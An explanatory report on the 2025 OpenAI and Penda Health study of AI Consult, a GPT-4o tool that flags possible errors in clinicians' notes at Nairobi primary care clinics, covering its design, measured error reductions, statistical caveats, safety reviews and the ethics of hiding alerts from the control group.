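# The AI Consult study by OpenAI and Penda Health in Nairobi (2025)

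## Penda Health's clinics and how AI Consult works

AI Consult is software that checks clinicians' notes during a patient's visit and warns of possible mistakes. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, built it on GPT-4o, a large language model (a program that learns to read and write from huge amounts of text) made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2025 Penda and OpenAI published a study of the tool's rollout, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). The rollout study compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool runs on, paid for the study and took part in the analysis and reporting.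 It also advised on the tool's further development, according to *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (OpenAI, 2025).

Both percentages are relative reductions, meaning the fall in the error rate as a share of the rate without the tool. An absolute reduction is the same fall in percentage points. A relative reduction alone doesn't show how many patients benefit, because that also depends on the starting rate. If a tool cuts errors from 40 in every 100 visits to 34, the absolute reduction is 6 percentage points and the relative reduction is 6 divided by 40, or 15%. If the starting rate were only 2 in 100, the same 15% would be 0.3 percentage points, or 3 in every 1,000 visits.

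A study of a sample of visits can only estimate such numbers, so researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval with each estimate. If they repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. An estimate of 15% with an interval from 5% to 25% suggests a real effect of uncertain size. If the interval ran from −5% to 35%, the data would be compatible with no effect, because the interval includes zero.

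### The clinics and their clinicians

Penda began in 2012 as a social enterprise. By 2025 it ran 16 clinics, 15 in Nairobi County and one in neighbouring Kiambu, which together received about 400,000 visits a year. The clinics are open day and night and have their own laboratories and pharmacies. Their patients range from newborns to the elderly, and many live in the city's informal settlements.

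Most of these patients see a clinical officer and need a referral to see a doctor. Clinical officers study for three years and complete a one-year supervised internship, after which they may diagnose and prescribe on their own. They deliver most of Kenya's primary care because doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), the report of a later randomized trial of AI Consult.

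Clinical officers treat patients of all ages for problems in any organ system, often on the same day and without a senior colleague to ask. Patients tend to arrive late in an illness, and diagnostic equipment is limited. Korom and colleagues cite Kenyan research in which health workers often strayed from national guidelines, overprescribed antibiotics, overlooked second illnesses and made diagnoses late.

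Two of Penda's clinicians, Korom and Kiptinness, had already argued that these conditions suit clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians relevant knowledge while they treat a patient. In their 2022 conference abstract, *Primary care in Kenya*, they wrote that a generalist in Nairobi has more room to improve than most clinicians in rich countries, who are specialists and already do good work. Software has little to add for those specialists, they argued, and easily gets in the way.

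### Reminders, then a button

In 2017, Penda adopted a cloud-based electronic medical record (EMR), the software in which clinicians document a visit. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees into the EMR that reminded clinicians what to do for common conditions, without using a language model. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines at Penda rose within 12 months from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, although Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time. Penda therefore introduced AI Consult in clinics that already followed written guidelines far better than most in Kenya.

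But clinical officers still took incomplete patient histories and missed diagnoses in the many cases that no decision tree covered. After the release of ChatGPT, Penda's chief medical officer, Robert Korom, saw a way to help with those cases, and Penda launched version 1 of AI Consult in February 2024.

In version 1, clinicians requested a response by pressing a button in the EMR and picking one of several prompts, the written instructions sent to the model along with the notes. One prompt produced a long consultation with teaching points, another a single paragraph of advice, and a third a management plan for the diagnosis. In September 2024 Penda added a fourth, which critiqued the notes. Clinicians strongly preferred the single paragraph. Penda audited 100 responses and found none harmful.

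Low uptake was AI Consult's weak point. Korom and colleagues put uptake at about 60% of visits, without giving a date. The system's logs show lower use. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits between February and September 2024. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) counted use in 46.8% of consultations from July to September, though 7 of the 16 clinics had passed 60% by September. Korom and colleagues' figure may come from a later month.

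Unreliable internet connections explain some of the missing visits, and clinicians' choices explain others. In interviews, some clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that they saved the tool for complex or ambiguous cases and might never open it if a case looked familiar. This is a poor way to catch errors, because a clinician who has overlooked something has no reason to open the tool.

### From a note to a coloured alert

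The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs in every visit and has no button. Korom and colleagues call this version simply AI Consult.

The process starts when a clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record and clicks elsewhere: the chief complaint, the clinical notes, the investigations (laboratory tests and scans), the diagnosis or the medications. The EMR then sends the documentation so far to GPT-4o, without patient identifiers, while the clinician keeps working. Keeping identifiers out depends partly on the clinicians, whom Penda trains not to type names into their notes. When Penda's data team checked the notes for the rollout study, it found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000.

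Each call opens a new conversation, so the model has no memory of its earlier answers in the same visit. It receives the patient's data and long instructions that differ for each part of the record. The instructions describe the setting (a clinic in Nairobi with clinical officers), summarise guidelines, define the three colours and give worked examples of each. In the treatment instructions, for example, red covers giving antibiotics for a confirmed viral illness, or having no plan for fluids and zinc for a severely dehydrated child. Yellow covers a drug that is acceptable but not the first choice. Under the instructions for investigations, the model should not penalise a clinician for omitting a test that only a larger hospital can do.

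The treatment instructions include local details, such as a note that Zefcolin is a cough syrup and not a cephalosporin antibiotic. Clinicians had complained about this mix-up in version 1. Penda put its local guidance into the instructions instead of retraining the model on Kenyan data, and it can swap in a different model without rebuilding the tool.

It also means that only the written instructions define the difference between yellow and red, and GPT-4o has to interpret them each time. They are not always consistent. The vital signs instructions list a missing breathing rate in a patient with a respiratory complaint under yellow and, a few lines later, as a trigger for red.

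AI Consult returns one of three colours, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees a checkmark and doesn't need to act. Yellow means moderate concerns, and a ringing bell appears with a message the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem, and a pop-up appears that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing.

Clinicians only have to acknowledge a red alert. They can close the pop-up and leave the plan as it was, because Penda designed the tool to point out possible errors for a person to verify. This is also practical, since the model receives only the typed notes and the clinician is in the room with the patient.

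Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described a yellow alert in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. Njeri had taken a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose for a cold when the alert suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. The alert contained no diagnosis, but it prompted an examination that Njeri would otherwise have skipped. Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

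### A prescription for metronidazole

A case in the appendix of the rollout study shows a red alert from start to finish. A mother brought in a 17-month-old child who weighed 11.5 kg. The child had vomited the day before but had since stopped, and now had watery diarrhoea with mucus but no blood. The child was breastfeeding well and had no fever or signs of dehydration. The laboratory examined the stool under a microscope and found no parasites.

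The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and prescribed oral rehydration salts, zinc and a five-day course of metronidazole, a drug that kills certain bacteria and protozoa (single-celled parasites). GPT-4o returned a red response to the treatment plan because metronidazole is not indicated for uncomplicated gastroenteritis without an identified protozoal infection, so the child would be taking an antibiotic needlessly. The suggested action was to stop the metronidazole, continue the fluids and zinc, and teach the mother the signs of dehydration.

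The clinician removed the drug. The final record also gives a more exact fluid instruction of 115 ml after every loose stool. That is 10 ml per kilogram of body weight, the amount Penda's treatment instructions list for a child without dehydration. Korom and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the tool works this well.

### Timing, thresholds and speed

Penda went through many rounds of testing, and the hardest question was when to call the model. Its first idea was to call it when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the next steps, and had to take them back awkwardly if the model's feedback contradicted them. Calling the model too early is no better, because it produces feedback on unfinished notes. Penda settled on calling it when the clinician leaves a field.

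AI Consult runs when a clinician leaves a box. At first, if a red alert popped up while the clinician was typing in the next box, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving that box. AI Consult then ran again on half-written notes, which could bring up another red alert. Engineers changed the trigger to ignore such clicks.

Penda worried that too many warnings would cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians get used to dismissing them. In early tests the model returned red far too often for gaps in the patient's history. The requests were not unreasonable, but meeting them all would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians take notes, so Penda rewrote the instructions to be more lenient. It kept red for missing vital signs because it considered no examination complete without them. Other false alarms appeared only in live use, such as warnings about missing blood pressure readings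 in children, which Penda does not routinely take.

The first build showed only red pop-ups. Penda then added the yellow bell for problems that deserve attention but not an interruption. The green checkmark came later, because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was coming.

AI Consult slowed down badly once half of Penda's clinicians had it, partly because so many requests were going out at once. Staff who sat in on consultations noticed that advice was arriving too late to use. Penda reworked the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

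Penda also chose its model, GPT-4o, for speed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better on difficult medical questions. On HealthBench, OpenAI's own test of models on health tasks, the 2025 reasoning model o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o. The newer models were not yet available when the study began, but Penda also judged that clinicians would not use advice that came after the decision, however good it was, and accepted a weaker model to get a faster one. GPT-4o was cheap as well. In the later trial, an almost identical tool cost about four US cents per patient.

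### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

On 30 January 2025 Penda switched AI Consult on for half of its clinicians. For the other half it ran the tool in shadow mode, in which the model processed the notes and the system logged the colours without showing them to the clinicians. Penda could then compare what happened when clinicians saw a red alert and when it was hidden.

Its main measure was the left-in-red rate, the share of visits in which the last response in at least one category was red. When a clinician changes the plan after a red alert, AI Consult runs again, and the new response will probably be yellow or green if the change dealt with the problem. If the clinician changes nothing, the visit counts as left in red.

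At the start of the first month, which Korom and colleagues call the induction period, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were doing hardly better than those who could not. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found that they were generally sound but that clinicians were often ignoring them.

Penda responded with what it called active deployment, which ran through the main study period, from 1 March to 18 April. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others. Training sessions went over real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. Some clinicians usually wrote up visits afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to type during the consultation. It also sent each clinician in the AI group their left-in-red rate and told them which tenth of the group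 they fell into, and many were surprised by their ranking.

The rate in the AI group fell to 20%, while the rate in the non-AI group stayed at about 40%. Coaching may not explain the whole drop, because Penda had also just made the tool faster and more reliable. The measure is also imperfect because it tracks whether the model still flags a problem. A clinician who rightly overrules a bad alert counts as a failure, and one who adds a sentence to the notes just to clear an alert can count as a success.

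Clinicians also varied widely around the average. Among those with the tool, the 10th percentile of the left-in-red rate (the cutoff for the most responsive tenth) fell from 20% to zero. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again in the final weeks, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had stopped engaging with the tool.

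## Physicians' ratings of clinical errors with and without the tool

For their main results, Korom and colleagues had physicians outside Penda judge the records of a random sample of visits, because a lower left-in-red rate doesn't mean patients got better care.

### How the comparison worked

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of its 15 Nairobi clinics access to AI Consult, so the study compared colleagues who worked in the same places and saw similar patients. After some clinicians left before the rollout began, the AI group had 57 clinicians and the non-AI group had 49.

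Penda's clinics recorded 87,931 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025, and 52,409 of them (59.6%) were eligible. The researchers left out visits in which clinicians don't normally write notes, such as requests for over-the-counter medicines or laboratory tests. They also left out dental and telemedicine visits, routine baby checks, visits for a blood pressure programme, visits without a clinical officer, and visits to the Kiambu clinic, which was outside the county where they had sought approval. Patients had signed Penda's general consent form in 40,745 of the eligible visits. The ethics committee required no separate consent, because patients received the care they would have received in the rollout anyway.

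The researchers then excluded 1,166 visits in which clinicians from both groups saw the patient, mostly at shift changes. This left 39,579 visits, with 20,589 in the AI group and 18,990 in the non-AI group, which matches the study's table. The study's abstract and OpenAI's announcement both give a total of 39,849, and the announcement lists 20,859 visits in the AI group. Someone apparently transposed two digits in the AI group's count, which added 270 visits to the total. This doesn't affect the error rates, which come from the rated sample.

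That sample contained 5,666 visits from the whole study. OpenAI chose 108 physicians to rate them, 29 of them from Kenya. Most were family doctors, general practitioners, emergency physicians, internists or paediatricians. The raters saw the patient's details, the clinician's notes, any test results, the diagnosis and the treatment plan. They also had a description of what a Penda clinic can do, so they knew, for example, that clinicians had no otoscopes for looking inside the ear. They didn't know which group a visit came from, and nobody had told them about AI Consult or the study.

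Physicians gave each visit four scores from 1 to 5, for the history and physical examination, the investigations, the diagnosis and the treatment. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. A treatment could score 2 for a minor dosing mistake or an unnecessarily broad antibiotic, and 1 for an antibiotic with no documented reason. This broad definition may help explain why the physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the non-AI group's visits.

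### Error rates in the two groups

The main results cover only the main period, the seven weeks from 1 March. About 60% of the visits fell in this period, so the main percentages are based on somewhat more than 3,000 rated visits, not all 40,000 visits. The error rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the published reductions.

| Category | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Number needed to treat | Adjusted relative reduction (95% interval) |
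|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 | 25.3% (9.7% to 38.2%) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 | 9.8% (−0.8% to 19.3%) |
| Diagnosis | 34.5% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 | 16.8% (6.9% to 25.6%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 | 12.2% (5.1% to 18.8%) |

The number needed to treat is 1 divided by the absolute reduction in the error rate. Diagnostic errors fell by about 5.5 percentage points, so clinicians would have to use the tool in about 18 visits (1 ÷ 0.055) to avoid one diagnostic error. For treatment errors, the number is 14. Both numbers are low for any medical intervention, but they are based on errors marked on a rating form, not on whether patients recovered sooner. Even with the tool, half of the treatment plans contained an error by the raters' standard.

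The adjusted results in the last column account for the similarity among visits handled by the same clinician, which the simple comparison ignores. The visits come from only 106 clinicians, who saw a median of about 400 patients each, so if a few careless clinicians happened to land in the non-AI group, their habits would show up in many visits. The adjusted model also accounts for the clinic and for the patient's age, sex and method of payment. The clinic matters because 43% of the AI group's visits took place along the Thika Road, compared with 34% of the non-AI group's.

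The estimated effects on diagnosis and treatment hardly change under this adjustment, and the effect on history shrinks but remains clear. The effect on investigations is no longer statistically significant. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, rises from 0.034 to 0.069, above the researchers' preset threshold of 0.05. The size of the estimate barely changes, so the tool may still have improved investigations, but the evidence is weaker than for the other three categories.

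The raters also judged how urgent each case was, and the researchers found no obvious trend in the tool's effect by urgency. There were too few high-acuity cases, where mistakes are most dangerous, to tell whether the tool helps. For these cases, the confidence intervals for the reduction in errors include zero for both diagnosis (−13.7% to 35.1%) and treatment (−5.3% to 23.8%).

### Better notes or better care

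The scale for rating investigations also penalised missing tests more than unjustified ones. A clinician who omitted a potentially helpful test scored 2 or lower, which counted as an error, while one who ordered an unjustified test scored 3, which did not. A tool that only led clinicians to order more tests would therefore appear to reduce errors. The raters also marked specific faults, or failure modes, and these are consistent with this concern. Missing key tests fell from 36.5% of visits to 32.9%, while unjustified tests rose from 13.9% to 15.8%. Chance could easily explain the rise (p = 0.134), but the main score would not have detected it even if it were real. Over-ordering matters for patients who pay for their own tests.

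More generally, the ratings may partly reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because the raters judged care entirely from written notes and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the non-AI group. If two clinicians both see pus on a child's tonsils and prescribe the same antibiotic, but only one writes down the pus, a rater may accept that clinician's prescription and mark the other's as unjustified. The rating form almost requires this, since an antibiotic with "no indication based on documented findings" gets the lowest treatment score.

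Several of the largest changes in the failure modes do concern what clinicians wrote down:

| Failure mode | Non-AI group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Key details missing from the history | 69.1% | 58.9% |
| Relevant physical examination not documented | 45.2% | 34.3% |
| Patient advice or follow-up plan missing | 62.6% | 55.4% |
| Inappropriate medication | 59.4% | 52.3% |
| Primary diagnosis likely incorrect | 26.5% | 23.2% |
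| Relevant additional diagnosis missing | 26.7% | 27.0% |

Better notes may reflect better care. A clinician who has to record a chest examination may actually do one, and so may catch a pneumonia. Agweyu and colleagues, whose later trial also found that documentation was rated better with the tool, write that improved documentation "mediated" the fall in errors in the rollout study. That is plausible, but the ratings can't show whether clinicians examined more patients or just recorded more of their examinations.

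The fall in wrong primary diagnoses is harder to explain by longer notes alone, although a fuller note can make a diagnosis look better supported. The fall is also modest, and its p-value of 0.032 is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers compared 25 failure modes. With that many comparisons, about one would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. All the results for the four main categories remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but the same correction across the 25 failure modes would make this result non-significant. The evidence for a drop in inappropriate medication is much stronger (p below 0.001), and prescribing affects the patient directly. But raters still relied on the notes to judge whether a drug was appropriate.

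Clinicians with the tool missed additional diagnoses about as often as clinicians without it. This is odd, because Penda instructed the model to return red when a clinician leaves out an evident second diagnosis such as anaemia. AI Consult caught such an omission in the example OpenAI chose for its announcement, where a clinician treated a vomiting toddler for tonsillitis but missed the anaemia shown by the blood test.

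### Physicians who disagreed, and models as raters

Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, which allows a check on how consistent the ratings were. Their treatment scores fell within one point of each other 67% of the time. For the yes-or-no question of whether there was an error, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

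kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between raters, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The study's values ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for investigations, which researchers conventionally call "fair". Roughly half of visits had treatment errors, so two physicians rating at random would agree about 50% of the time. A kappa of 0.22 implies that the study's physicians agreed about 61% of the time.

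The raters' agreement was poor for a study's main outcome, despite training calls, worked examples and regular office hours for questions. This makes the absolute error rates uncertain, and a different panel might have put treatment errors at 40% or 70%. The comparison between the groups is less affected because the raters were blinded, so their random disagreements should affect both groups alike. Such noise usually makes a real difference look smaller. However, blinding doesn't remove the effect of a preference that the raters share. If physicians generally think better of a thorough note, they will favour the AI group without knowing that it exists.

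The researchers also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate all the visits using the same form. The models mostly agreed with the physicians somewhat more than the physicians agreed with each other. The effects were mostly larger in the models' ratings. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings and 19.1% in o3's, compared with 12.7% in the physicians'. History errors fell by about 46% in the models' ratings and 32% in the physicians'.

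Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as a reason to be wary of these larger numbers. According to this law, a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. AI Consult is itself a language model that assesses notes, so clinicians who revise their notes to clear its alerts may produce notes that other language models rate highly, whether or not the patient benefits.

After adjustment for differences between clinicians, the reduction in treatment errors falls to 12.8% with GPT-4.1 and 11.7% with o3, almost the same as the physicians' 12.2%. The reduction in history-taking errors stays far larger, at about 40% compared with the physicians' 25%. The models' ratings therefore show a larger benefit than the physicians' mostly in history-taking, the category that depends most directly on what clinicians write. Goodhart's law would predict that, though the models may also just be more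 consistent at spotting missing details. The study describes the adjusted model-based effects as statistically significant, but the 4.5% reduction in investigation errors with GPT-4.1 as the rater is not (p = 0.265).

A milder version of the same problem applies to the physicians, because their form and the tool's instructions share some criteria. For example, both penalise a clinician who doesn't list malnutrition for a child whose upper-arm measurement indicates it. Sensible medical standards naturally overlap, which helps explain why the tool's colours matched the physicians' ratings fairly well. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment response was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Error rates for diagnosis and history followed the same pattern. The error rate for investigations was about 30% whatever the colour, which is one more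 reason to put little weight on that category.

### The tool and the coaching came together

Penda aimed its active deployment, including coaching, at the AI group because clinicians in the non-AI group saw no alerts to act on. Differences between the groups in the main period therefore reflect the combined effect of the software and the coaching.

During the induction period, the AI group had the tool but no active coaching, so the results give some idea of the software's effect alone. Diagnostic errors were 6.4% lower than in the non-AI group (interval −5.6% to 17.1%) and treatment errors were 4.3% lower (−3.0% to 11.1%), but neither difference was significant. History errors were already 16.7% lower and investigation errors 13.8% lower, both significantly. Access to the tool alone thus came with better notes and fewer missing tests, but not with a demonstrable improvement in the more important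 decisions about diagnosis and treatment.

Korom and colleagues take the larger effects in the main period as evidence that active deployment worked, and describe the increase as significant. This goes too far for diagnosis and treatment, where a rough calculation from the published intervals gives p-values of about 0.18 and 0.07, respectively, for the change in effect between the two periods. Coaching also wasn't the only thing that changed, since Penda had improved the software during the first month and clinicians had had time to get used to it. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have needed a group of clinicians who had the tool but were never coached.

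Another bias may have made the measured effect too small. The two groups worked side by side, so clinicians without the tool could have picked up better habits from colleagues who had it. There is little sign of this in the hidden alerts, as the non-AI group's left-in-red rate stayed near 40% throughout.

The 16% and 13% reductions are the combined effect of the software, coaching and incentives. For a clinic that installs similar software without the coaching, only the results from the induction period are relevant. The incentives also affect comparisons with the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, which added none to promote use of the tool.

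OpenAI also highlights larger effects in visits with at least one red alert, where diagnostic errors were 31% lower and treatment errors 18% lower. But the tool itself changed which visits had red alerts. Clinicians in the AI group learned to avoid some of them, and the share of their visits in which the first response in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the non-AI group's share stayed at 45% to 50%. The red-alert visits in the two groups were therefore no longer the same mix of cases, so randomisation doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between them. The bias could go in either direction. The results for all visits don't have this problem.

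### From the sample to 400,000 visits

The study and OpenAI's announcement both state that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year at Penda, and treatment errors in about 29,000. These numbers come from multiplying the absolute reductions by all of Penda's annual visits:

- Diagnosis: 400,000 × 5.53% ≈ 22,100
- Treatment: 400,000 × 7.22% ≈ 28,900

But only 59.6% of recorded visits met the study's criteria. Most of the others were visits in which clinicians don't usually write notes, so AI Consult would have little or nothing to check. The following correction is a calculation from the published figures and not a result of the study. If the same share of annual visits is eligible, the tool would apply to about 238,000 of them:

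- Diagnosis: 238,400 × 5.53% ≈ 13,200
- Treatment: 238,400 × 7.22% ≈ 17,200

Adding the Kiambu clinic back in would raise the eligible share only to about 62%. The uncertainty in the estimates matters more, because the interval for the relative reduction in diagnostic errors means the estimate of 13,200 could be as low as about 6,000 or as high as about 20,000. All of these figures assume that Penda would keep up its coaching and that the effect would last beyond the seven-week main period.

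### OpenAI's part in the study

OpenAI and Penda both had an interest in a good result. OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse and report it, and selected the physician raters. Penda's staff led the study, which evaluated Penda's own product. The study discloses OpenAI's funding and roles, and the blinding limits how far either organisation could have influenced individual ratings.

The researchers also published the instructions AI Consult sends to the model, the full rating form and the analysis code. They did not release the patient data, citing privacy and data protection rules. Other researchers can check the methods and the arithmetic, but they can't rerun the analysis or have a new panel of physicians rate the same visits.

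## Safety reviews and how clinicians used the tool

AI Consult is meant to catch errors, but it can also cause them if clinicians follow wrong advice. Three groups of reviewers have looked for harmful advice from the tool. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's quality team audited version 1 early in its deployment. Agweyu and colleagues then had physicians review version 1 records from July to September 2024. In the later randomized PATH trial, named after the health organisation that sponsored it, a panel judged red alerts from the automatic version.

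| Review | Who judged | What they judged | Harmful or unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda's audit | Penda's quality team | 99 version 1 responses | None |
| Records review | About 30 Kenyan physicians | 1,469 version 1 responses, all of the longest type | 7.8% |
| PATH trial | Six Kenyan family physicians | 1,000 red alerts from the automatic version | 4.2% |

### Why the results differ

In the audit, the quality team gave each response a single score from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). A response could get a 1 for encouraging unnecessary tests, offering an inappropriate diagnosis or recommending a treatment that was wrong for the setting. The team gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3. It excluded one of the 100 visits because the notes had too little detail to judge.

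The physicians in the records review, answering a separate question about harm, found actively harmful recommendations in 115 responses. They rated 37 of these as major concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problem was an inappropriate drug (54 responses), followed by a failure to raise a critical alternative diagnosis (37). They also found hallucinations, meaning fabricated or clinically inaccurate statements, in 50 responses (3.4%). In one, the model took "FGC", shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean "female genital circumcision". In another, it flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal without accounting for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

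The gap between the audit and the records review is probably not due to chance. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the probability of finding none in 99 would be 0.922^99, or about 1 in 3,000. Counting only the major concerns lowers the rate to 2.5% and raises the probability to about 8%. The two results are therefore compatible if Penda's team reserved its lowest scores for serious problems.

The audit and the records review also used different methods, which would widen the gap between their results. A single overall score can hide one bad suggestion in an otherwise useful response. The records review covered only the "comprehensive consult", which is several paragraphs long and so has more room for mistakes. Clinicians chose it in only about 15% of their interactions with version 1, so the audit's random sample probably consisted mostly of shorter responses.

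The records review also counted omissions as harm. The researchers re-examined the major concerns and found that many were judgement calls and most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written. One physician had contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns. The 7.8% therefore probably overstates how often version 1 proposed something new and dangerous. Endorsing a bad prescription is still a failure, because the tool was meant to catch such errors.

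In the PATH trial, the panel rated 49.4% of the red alerts as definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4% as mostly so. It rated 3.1% as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% as clearly unsafe. The panel looked only at red alerts, so these ratings don't show that the automatic version is safer than version 1. If the model had returned green for a dangerous plan, the case would not have been in the sample.

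Penda was closely involved in the audit and the records review. Its human resources department recruited the physicians for the records review, who first had to score 30 practice records. Four of the paper's authors, two of them from Penda, set the reference answers. The PATH trial's panel was independent, although Agweyu and colleagues disclose that two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for AI Consult but had no role in the trial.

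### Which advice clinicians followed

Of the 115 harmful recommendations in the records review, 67 reached the final notes, 25 in full and 42 in part. Clinicians made less use of good advice. The physicians saw a safety risk in the clinician's first notes in 547 visits, and the tool helped to remove or reduce it in 118 of these, or 8.0% of all visits reviewed. The paper's abstract describes the risk as "fully mitigated" in all 118, but its results section lists 67 as fully mitigated and 51 as partially mitigated.

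Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of harmful advice but only 22% of beneficial advice. The comparison may be unfair to the clinicians. When the advice supported a bad treatment already in the notes, a clinician who did nothing could count as having followed harmful advice. Following good advice usually meant editing the notes, and clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of visits. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the patients concerned and found no adverse outcomes from the harmful advice.

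Health workers at two Nigerian clinics were more willing to revise their decisions. They changed their prescribing for more than half of patients after feedback from a language model, according to *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026). They drafted a care plan for each patient and could then revise it, whereas Penda's clinicians had to fit version 1 into their ordinary work.

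In the PATH trial, clinicians fully followed the advice in red alerts in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3%, and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel judged their decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so in at least 48.4% of cases it judged a decision unjustified even though the clinician had followed at least part of the advice. The panel evidently expected clinicians to follow more of it. However, the panel saw only the records, and clinicians may have had reasons they did not write down.

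### Twelve safety reports and two deaths

Any Penda employee can report a safety concern through the company's reporting system, including near misses and unavoidable harm such as a new drug allergy. Korom and colleagues describe 12 reports from the rollout study, seven in the AI group and five in the non-AI group. These numbers are too small to compare, and the system only captures problems that someone notices and reports.

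One patient died in each group. The patient in the non-AI group was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. AI Consult was running in shadow mode, so the clinician could not see its several red alerts recommending closer evaluation of the heart and lungs. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saturation died during the induction period. AI Consult had returned several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably and Penda was not yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them.

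Korom and colleagues judged in hindsight that both deaths were potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. Nearly half of visits in the non-AI group began with a red response, so a red alert in a case that ended badly is weak evidence on its own. The content of these alerts is better evidence because it matched the danger each patient was in, but nobody can know whether acting on it would have saved them.

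Hidden red alerts also covered two other cases in the non-AI group, a missed anaemia work-up and an unsafe prescription for a newborn. In the AI group, there were two more cases in which the clinician missed or did not follow useful guidance. AI Consult itself failed in three:

- a misdiagnosed peptic ulcer in a child
- a drug that should not be given in the first three months of pregnancy
- an overlooked positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium

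In the last three of the 12 cases, the notes lacked the necessary detail or the patient left before care was complete.

Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice created a new risk. However, the tool may still contribute to harm when it misses a danger, because a clinician who sees a green checkmark beside an unsafe prescription has less reason to look at it again.

### Hidden warnings and consent

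The chest pain case raises an ethical question, because Penda's system had logged a warning about a patient in danger and the study's design hid it from the clinician. The study had the necessary approvals from Amref Health Africa's ethics committee, Kenya's Ministry of Health, its Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County, and a research licence from the national science commission. Penda's general consent form covered follow-up calls and the use of records for research without patient identifiers, but agreeing to the use of one's records is different from agreeing to see a clinician whose warnings are hidden. Patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study, and none did.

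The case for withholding the tool is that nobody knew whether it helped. Clinicians who had it showed no clear improvement in diagnosis or treatment during the first month, and its alerts could have distracted or misled them. Researchers call this uncertainty equipoise, and it is the usual justification for assigning patients or clinicians at random. Patients in the non-AI group received Penda's usual care, and without such a group Penda could not have measured the tool's effect.

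Equipoise is a weaker defence for hiding an alert once a computer has flagged a threat to a particular patient's life. Penda could have asked a senior clinician to watch for the most urgent hidden alerts and step in. With over 8,000 model calls a day, the clinician would have needed a much narrower category than red alerts, and each intervention would have made the two study groups more alike. Penda instead reviewed cases quickly after an adverse event.

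The PATH trial disabled the tool in its control arm. Patients and clinicians gave written consent, and an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. These arrangements gave patients more say and more protection. However, disabling the tool does not help a control patient with chest pain, who would get the same care as before, but with no record of a missed warning.

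### Learning medicine or learning the tool

Clinicians in the AI group resolved more of their red alerts once the coaching began, and they also triggered fewer. Red first responses fell from 45% to 35% of visits. Korom and colleagues interpreted this fall as a sign that clinicians were learning, because a first response reflects what clinicians write before the tool has commented on it.

For treatment plans alone, the researchers report that red responses fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, and they conclude that clinicians avoided one important initial treatment error for every 7 to 10 patients. The true number of errors avoided is probably smaller, because this estimate counts every red response as an important error, and the physician raters found no treatment error in about a third of the visits whose treatment plan was left in red.

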